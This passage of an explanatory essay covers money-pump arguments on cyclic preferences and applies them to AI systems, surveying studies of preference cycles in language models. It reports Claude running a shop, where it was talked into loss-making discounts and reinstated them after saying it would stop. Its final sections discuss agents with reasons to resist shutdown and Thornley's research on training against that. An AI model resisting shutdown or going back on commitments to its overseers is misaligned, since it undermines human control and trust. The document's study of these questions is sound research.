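That broader measure can be positive even for someone whose preferences are consistent. Suppose a woman buys two loaves at $2 each in the week she is paid, and one loaf at $1 the week after, when she has only a dollar left. She spends $5. If she had bought one loaf in the first week and two in the second, she would have spent $4, so her total money pump is $1. But her choices don't conflict, because she couldn't afford two loaves in the second week. The $1 is what she lost through timing, and it isn't evidence that her preferences are cyclic.

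In *A Stronger Case for Transitive Preferences*, Turocy (2005) considers what happens to people with cyclic preferences when chance, rather than someone trying to exploit them, decides what is available. Supermarkets, for example, don't set their prices to exploit one household's inconsistencies. In each period, the chooser gets a random pair of goods and has to consume one of them. She can't decline both, but she also owns nothing that she could lose in a trade. She aims to consume the goods in certain proportions over time.

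Suppose an agent chooses between pairs drawn from three goods, and every pair is equally likely. If she always chooses the first good over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, she consumes each good a third of the time. An agent without cyclic preferences can consume the goods in the same proportions by ranking them 1, 2, 3 half the time and 3, 2, 1 the other half. Turocy proves that whatever proportions an agent can reach with the help of cyclic choices, she can also reach by switching at random between rankings.

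Turocy concludes that cyclic choice brings no benefit here to offset the risk of exploitation. However, the cyclic chooser doesn't lose anything either, since she gets the proportions she wants. She would lose only if someone discovered her cycle and arranged the offers to suit it, and Turocy thinks those conditions are unlikely to arise by chance.

### Steps that can't be taken back

In *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990), the philosopher Warren Quinn described a series of choices in which no exploiter collects anything. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may either leave the dial alone or turn it up one setting and receive $10,000. He may never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers the next setting and the money. But the highest settings are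 so painful that he would gladly give back his whole fortune to return to 0.

The self-torturer's preferences form a cycle of 1,001 options. He can decline any step, but he can't reverse one he has taken. If he never declines, he ends up in agony with $10 million, and he would rather have kept what he had at the start.

This is not quite a money pump, because agony with $10 million isn't a souring of setting 0. It would become one if someone then offered to switch off the device for $10 million plus $20. He would accept and end up with what he started with, less $20. The rule against turning back prevents that payment, but it leaves him worse off than if he could make it.

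Whether foresight helps him depends on what happens after he declines. Suppose he prefers the higher of two settings if they are at most ten apart, and otherwise the lower. If his first refusal ended the offers, he could work backwards. At setting 989, he would know that going on leads to 1,000, eleven settings higher, so he would stop. For the same reason he would stop at 978 rather than go on to 989, and so on down to setting 10. At the start he would therefore expect to stop at 10, which he prefers to 0. He would collect $100,000 and never reach the painful settings.

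But Quinn's man can decline one week and turn the dial up the next. If he will get exactly 1,000 offers, his final setting equals the number he accepts. He prefers to accept each offer, however many of the others he accepts. If he has foresight, he therefore accepts all 1,000, just as the candidate with foresight accepted every trade when the dean repeated his offers.

Quinn answered that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though he will prefer the next setting when he reaches it. This is resolute choice, and Gustafsson's objection to choosing against one's preference applies to it. Quinn thought that most people are in a similar position in some part of their lives. For example, one more bite of food gives pleasure and makes no visible difference to a person's weight, but a great many bites together make a visible difference. The person can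 decline each bite, and nobody has to discover her preferences or arrange the offers.

Without the $10,000 payments, the man would be indifferent between neighbouring settings but would still prefer 0 to 1,000. His preferences would be intransitive but would contain no cycle of strict preferences for an exploiter to use. In 1987, George Schumm tried to extend the money-pump argument to such cases by using options with several attributes. Gustafsson's extension instead uses tickets that pay out on the roll of a die.

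Sven Ove Hansson objected to Schumm's version in *Money-pumps, self-torturers and the demons of real life* (1993). Mongin (2018) considers this essentially the same as his own objection to the version with chance, which is that the options needed to build a cycle don't always exist. For the man with the device, Schumm's method might require packages that each combine several levels of pain. But he has only one body, and how much one pain bothers him may depend on what else he is feeling. Mongin concludes that the extended argument is valid but limited in scope. If the necessary packages are impossible, even an exploiter who knew everything about the man's preferences could not use this method to make him pay.

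## Optional and compelled exchanges for AI systems

Some writers on AI use money pumps to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro sketched the argument in 2008, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed it. They claim that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will accept some series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. They expect developers to work hard to make advanced systems competent, and a competent system would avoid such trades. They conclude that advanced AI systems will act as if they maximised expected utility.

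In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) turns this into an argument with three premises. He thinks all three are false as stated, but that each points to a weaker claim worth considering.

| Premise | Bales's objection | What he thinks might survive |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that violates any axiom of expected utility theory can be led through trades to a sure loss | Nobody has shown this for the axiom of continuity | Drop continuity, or keep it as a simplifying assumption |
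| Advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way | Complete protection probably costs more than it is worth | AI will move towards being unexploitable, mainly where exploitation is a serious risk |
| Knowing that AI maximises expected utility helps us predict what it will do | Any behaviour at all maximises some utility function | The prediction is useful if we also know roughly what the AI's goals are |

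### Where declining enters the argument

Continuity fails if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would rather have B for certain than run any risk of C to get A. Such an agent will pay a penny to escape a risk of C, whether that risk is one in ten or one in a billion. The loss isn't guaranteed, because the penny buys some safety, though paying it looks foolish. Bales also doubts that advanced AI would avoid such payments. A system built to promote wellbeing might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad and pay to avoid any chance of it.

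The option to decline matters more for completeness. Bales suspects that some exploitability argument for this axiom succeeds, but he notes that Elliott Thornley disagrees and leaves the question open. The argument is harder to make for Bales's purpose, which is to predict what AI systems will do rather than say what would be rational. An AI system that always keeps what it has unless it prefers the offer will never make the first of the dean's two optional swaps. In Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump, the agent has to pay only if it follows Gustafsson's rule of caution, and developers might not build a system that does.

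The option to decline also weakens the second premise. Bales points out that immunity to hypothetical exploitation has no benefits. An exploiter must know the system's preferences, want to use them against it, and have the goods to trade. Choices can sometimes arise in an unlucky order without an exploiter, but he thinks this justifies only limited protection. A system that can refuse offers has an easier defence than putting all its preferences in order. It can ignore strangers, as people ignore doorstep sellers, or check with its operator before it trades.

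An exploiter may find an AI system's preferences much easier to learn than a person's. Bales mentions that an adversary might get hold of the system's source code. Even without the code, anyone with access to a public language model can ask it thousands of questions and look for a preference cycle in its answers.

Most real exploitation doesn't rely on disorderly preferences. Bales's examples include employers who use economic power or violence, states that threaten invasion, and fraudsters who lie. A threat works by taking away the victim's option to keep what they have, as the dean did when he tore up the contract. An AI system that maximises expected utility is just as exposed to threats as one that doesn't.

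Bales adds that giving a system orderly preferences has drawbacks. Developers could have used that time to teach the system about financial markets, where it might lose more money. Calculating expected utilities exactly is also impossible in practice once the system describes the world in enough detail. Finally, a system with cyclic preferences that prefers C to A might design a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will pay to get A instead of C, which its designer would regard as paying to make things worse.

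Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Its preferences may be cyclic, or it may want a banana at noon, a carrot at one and an apple at two. To infer cyclic preferences from an AI system's choices, a researcher has to assume that the options stay the same from one question to the next.

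### Why a language model might choose in cycles

A large language model takes a text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. It then picks the most probable word or draws one at random according to the probabilities. Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that this design makes cyclic preferences unavoidable, however large the model. Finding the most likely answer to a question about what to do is a different task from finding the action with the highest expected value.

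In his example, someone asks a model in separate conversations which of two actions it would rather perform. The model's probabilities are spread over four rankings:

| Ranking, best first | Probability | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | 0.2 | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | A | C | C |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | B | C | C |
| Likeliest answer | | A (0.6) | B (0.6) | C (0.6) |

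This is the same as the committee's voting cycle, except that rankings take the place of members. A model that always gives its most likely answer chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. If it samples its answers instead, three separate answers form a cycle 28% of the time.

Goldstein assumes that the model's probabilities for related questions are consistent with a single probability distribution over rankings. He also needs that distribution to be wide, because if one ranking had more than half the probability, the most likely answers would all follow that ranking. He expects training to keep the probabilities spread out, because it penalises extreme predictions.

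To pump the model, Goldstein asks whether it would "pay a small price to have A rather than B", then B rather than C, then C rather than A. He expects it to say yes each time. But his earlier question made the model choose between two actions, and here it can say no. It will say yes as often as it chose A over B only if the swap is worth the price on every ranking that puts A above B. If one fifth of the probability goes instead to the view that no swap is worth paying for, the probability of "yes" falls from 0.6 to 0.48. A model that gives the most likely answer then declines all three trades, although it still chooses in a cycle when it has to choose.

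If the model answers at random and remembers nothing between conversations, refusing once doesn't protect it, because the exploiter can open a new conversation and ask again. If it says "yes" 60% of the time, he has to ask five times on average to complete three trades. He also doesn't need the model's preferences to form a cycle. If the model sometimes pays to swap A for B and sometimes pays to swap B for A, he can trade them back and forth with it. That loss would come from randomness and a lack of memory, so it could happen even to a model whose every ranking is transitive.

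Goldstein accepts that a model can avoid the pump within a single conversation. Its earlier answers are part of the text it continues, so it can keep its later answers consistent with them. He compares this to resolute choice. He also suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources away from a dangerous AI system, and that short conversations might make this easier. A system that kept a record of its trades between conversations could consult it and refuse.

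### How often models choose in cycles

Goldstein's argument is theoretical, and experiments have found few cycles in capable models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to compare outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. The prompt allowed only the answers "A" and "B", so the models couldn't decline. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models, which dated from 2024, produced one in less than 1%.

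For *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) collected 60,000 choices between gambles from ten of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. They restricted each answer to a single token (a word or part of a word) naming one of the two gambles. They ran 600 statistical tests and found only 11 clear violations, all in versions that Meta had trained to converse or follow instructions. But half of these tests checked only whether a mixture of orderly rankings could explain the answers, and Goldstein's example would pass that test.

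Newer models show a similar pattern. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, using the standard method of pairwise choices. For each model and topic, they fitted a single ranking to some of the choices and used it to predict the rest. These predictions were correct 94.4% of the time on average, and the choices also passed checks for transitivity.

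In most such studies, nothing happens to the model as a result of its answer. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) instead required the model to pick one of two tasks and start work on it. The paper tested 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions from Quora and tasks from various occupations. On the Quora questions, more capable models had lower rates of cycles (a correlation of −0.67).

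Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found inconsistency in all seven open-weight (publicly downloadable) models they tested. These models also had to choose between two options, and the analysis treated a refusal as a coin toss. But the main test was stricter than looking for cycles. If a model chooses A over B 70% of the time, and B over C 70% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 70% of the time. A rate of 60% fails the test, even though the model's usual choices still rank A above B and B above C.

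Some failures were real cycles. In dilemmas where a runaway car must kill one of two people, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better than one ranking, which fits Goldstein's picture. On the car dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 14B behaved as if it had about five rankings and Gemma 4 31B as if it had one.

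This is weaker evidence of cyclic preferences than it seems, for two reasons. First, the test rules out a single ranking only if random error affects every option equally, but the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted allows more error for some options than others. Second, the AI models also failed the test when they judged which of two cities had more people. That question has a correct answer, so the inconsistency there must come from mistakes rather than preferences.

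### What a required choice adds

Requiring a choice can create cycles even when a model has no preferences. Wang and colleagues randomized which option came first, so a model that always picked the first option would give random results, and a quarter of its triples would form cycles. Some models came close to this. On the occupational tasks, Llama 3.3 70B had a 257-fold preference for whichever task came first. When Wang and colleagues excluded models with strong position biases, the link between capability and fewer cycles on these tasks became so weak that it could have been due to chance. The link remained on the Quora questions but was somewhat weaker.

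Wang and colleagues count such models as incoherent whatever the cause, but the cause matters for a money pump. A model that simply picks the first option doesn't prefer what it picks. It would never trade if every offer listed "keep what you have" first, but an exploiter could list "swap" first, and the model would then accept every offer, whatever the goods. It would lose even though it had the option to decline and no cycle in its preferences.

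Mazeika and colleagues think that models pick by position to express indifference when they aren't allowed to say so. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option was labelled A. It consistently took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000, which suggests that it wasn't answering blindly. But it could equally have a preferential gap around $3,000 rather than be indifferent, like the candidate who can't say whether a higher rank is worth $500. Raising the offer to $3,010 would help distinguish the two, since an indifferent model would then take the money, while a model with a gap might still pick by position.

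Many models give neutral or conditional answers when researchers allow them. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, such as truthfulness or privacy, and let them reply "Equal Preference" or "Depends". These two replies made up between 48.2% and 100% of answers, depending on the model. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell tested a finding from *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. GPT-4o showed this preference on a four-point scale with no middle option, but consistently valued the lives equally on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint.

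The low rates of cycles in capable models don't show that their preferences are complete, because the prompts gave the models no way to express a gap. The neutral answers don't establish that models have gaps either. "Equal Preference" sounds like indifference, and a model that answers "Depends" may just need more information. The models also had no existing option to keep, so they neither lost nor protected anything by giving a neutral answer.

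### Trading and bargaining

A real test would have to give a model something to hold, tell it which offers were coming, let it refuse each one, and charge a small fee. It would also have to check that the model's choices formed a cycle when it could keep what it had. None of these studies ran such a test, and nobody seems to have published one on a current system.

It is also unclear whether models would pay for what they choose. Wang and colleagues report that Zhou and Ackerman used models' preferred outcomes as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect. A model that won't work harder for an outcome it chose over another may also be unwilling to pay a fee for it, and Gustafsson's argument against cyclic preferences assumes that willingness.

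AI agents have lost money in trade for simpler reasons. In *Project Vend* (2025), the AI company Anthropic described how its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month. The model set the prices and could refuse any request, but customers talked it into giving them discount codes. It also gave some goods away and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. When an employee questioned the discounts, it announced it would end them, but it offered them again within days. It also did not take up an offer of $100 for soft drinks it could have bought for $15.

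These losses came from persuasion and poor judgment. Nobody led the model through a series of trades back to the good it started with, and its preferences among the goods played no obvious part. The option to decline trades gives an agent little protection if customers can persuade it to accept bad ones.

Agents may also fail to use the option to wait. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2025) describes a simulated market in which AI agents acted for customers and businesses. The customers' agents strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so replying quickly helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as making a better offer. An agent that buys too early gets a worse deal than it could have had, but this isn't a money pump, because it hasn't paid for something it already held.

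### Agents that can wait and agents with a deadline

Whether an AI system can decline a trade depends on what happens if it does nothing. A chatbot can answer a proposed trade with a question or a refusal. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the models had free time, a set of tools, and a command that let them end the session at any time. A program that manages a company's investments can usually leave them as they are.

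Other agents can decline trades only until a deadline. A shopping agent told to book a flight by Friday can turn down every airline on Tuesday. By Friday evening it can still refuse any one airline, but if it refuses them all, it fails at its task. An agent that asks its user for permission also has limited time, because asking has the same result as declining if the user replies after the offer has expired.

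A driverless car in traffic may have no neutral option, even for a second. Braking, steering and carrying on are all choices with consequences, and if the brakes fail, the car can't stay where it is. Tests that require a choice suit systems like this, because a cycle in a system's answers could also appear in its behaviour. The cycle could make a car's behaviour depend on which two options it faces, but couldn't by itself make the car give up something it could have kept.

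### Preferential gaps and shutdown

Shutdown is a case where developers might want an agent to have a preferential gap. Goldstein suggests that a language model may develop goals over a long conversation, and that the resulting agent could resist having the conversation cleared because its successor wouldn't share those goals. More generally, an agent that can achieve more by running longer has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

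Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between running for a shorter or longer time, but to still have preferences between outcomes in which they run for equally long. Suppose an agent collects coins, and its operators will switch it off after either one day or two. It can pay one coin to make the earlier shutdown less likely.

| What it does | Coins if it runs for one day | Coins if it runs for two days | Chance of two days | Average |
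|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 10 | 20 | 50% | 15 |
| Pays to interfere | 9 | 19 | 90% | 18 |

An agent that maximises its expected number of coins pays to interfere with the switch. Thornley's agent compares one-day results only with each other, and does the same for two-day results. Paying would leave it with fewer coins in both cases, so it leaves the switch alone.

An agent that is indifferent between a shorter and a longer run would still have a reason to prevent an early shutdown if the longer run came with one extra coin.

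The proposal relies on interference using up resources. If the agent could disable the switch for free, or gain coins over two days by doing so, neither disabling it nor leaving it alone would be worse for both lengths of time, so the agent could do either. Thornley argues that resisting shutdown nearly always uses up at least some resources. That is plausible for small amounts, but one act might both disable the switch and earn the agent something.

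In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024), Thornley and colleagues tested a training method on simple agents that moved around a grid, collected coins and could delay their own shutdown. The more often an agent chose to run for a particular length of time, the smaller the reward for that length became. Agents therefore did best by varying the length at random and collecting as many coins as they could each time. The method rewards agents for choosing as if they had a gap, but the setting was far simpler than those in which people use language models.

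The gap also has to last, because an agent that later came to prefer longer runs would have a reason to resist shutdown. The argument Bales examined predicts such a change, but Thornley's policy of refusing any option worse than one already turned down removes much of the pressure to change.

Further training may be a greater threat. Chawla and colleagues note that developers commonly train language models using a statistical model that gives each answer a single score. Like utilities, these scores can represent a preference or indifference but not a gap. If developers had people choose between shorter and longer runs and trained the agent on the resulting scores, they could give it the preference that Thornley wants to avoid.

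Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models choose more decisively, and Wang and colleagues found stronger preferences in more capable ones. Both studies required a choice, so they can't show whether preferential gaps close as models improve. Developers could test an agent by offering it a short run and a long run, then adding one coin to the long run. If the agent chose each run about equally often before the coin was added and always chose the long run afterward, it would no longer have the gap that Thornley's proposal needs.
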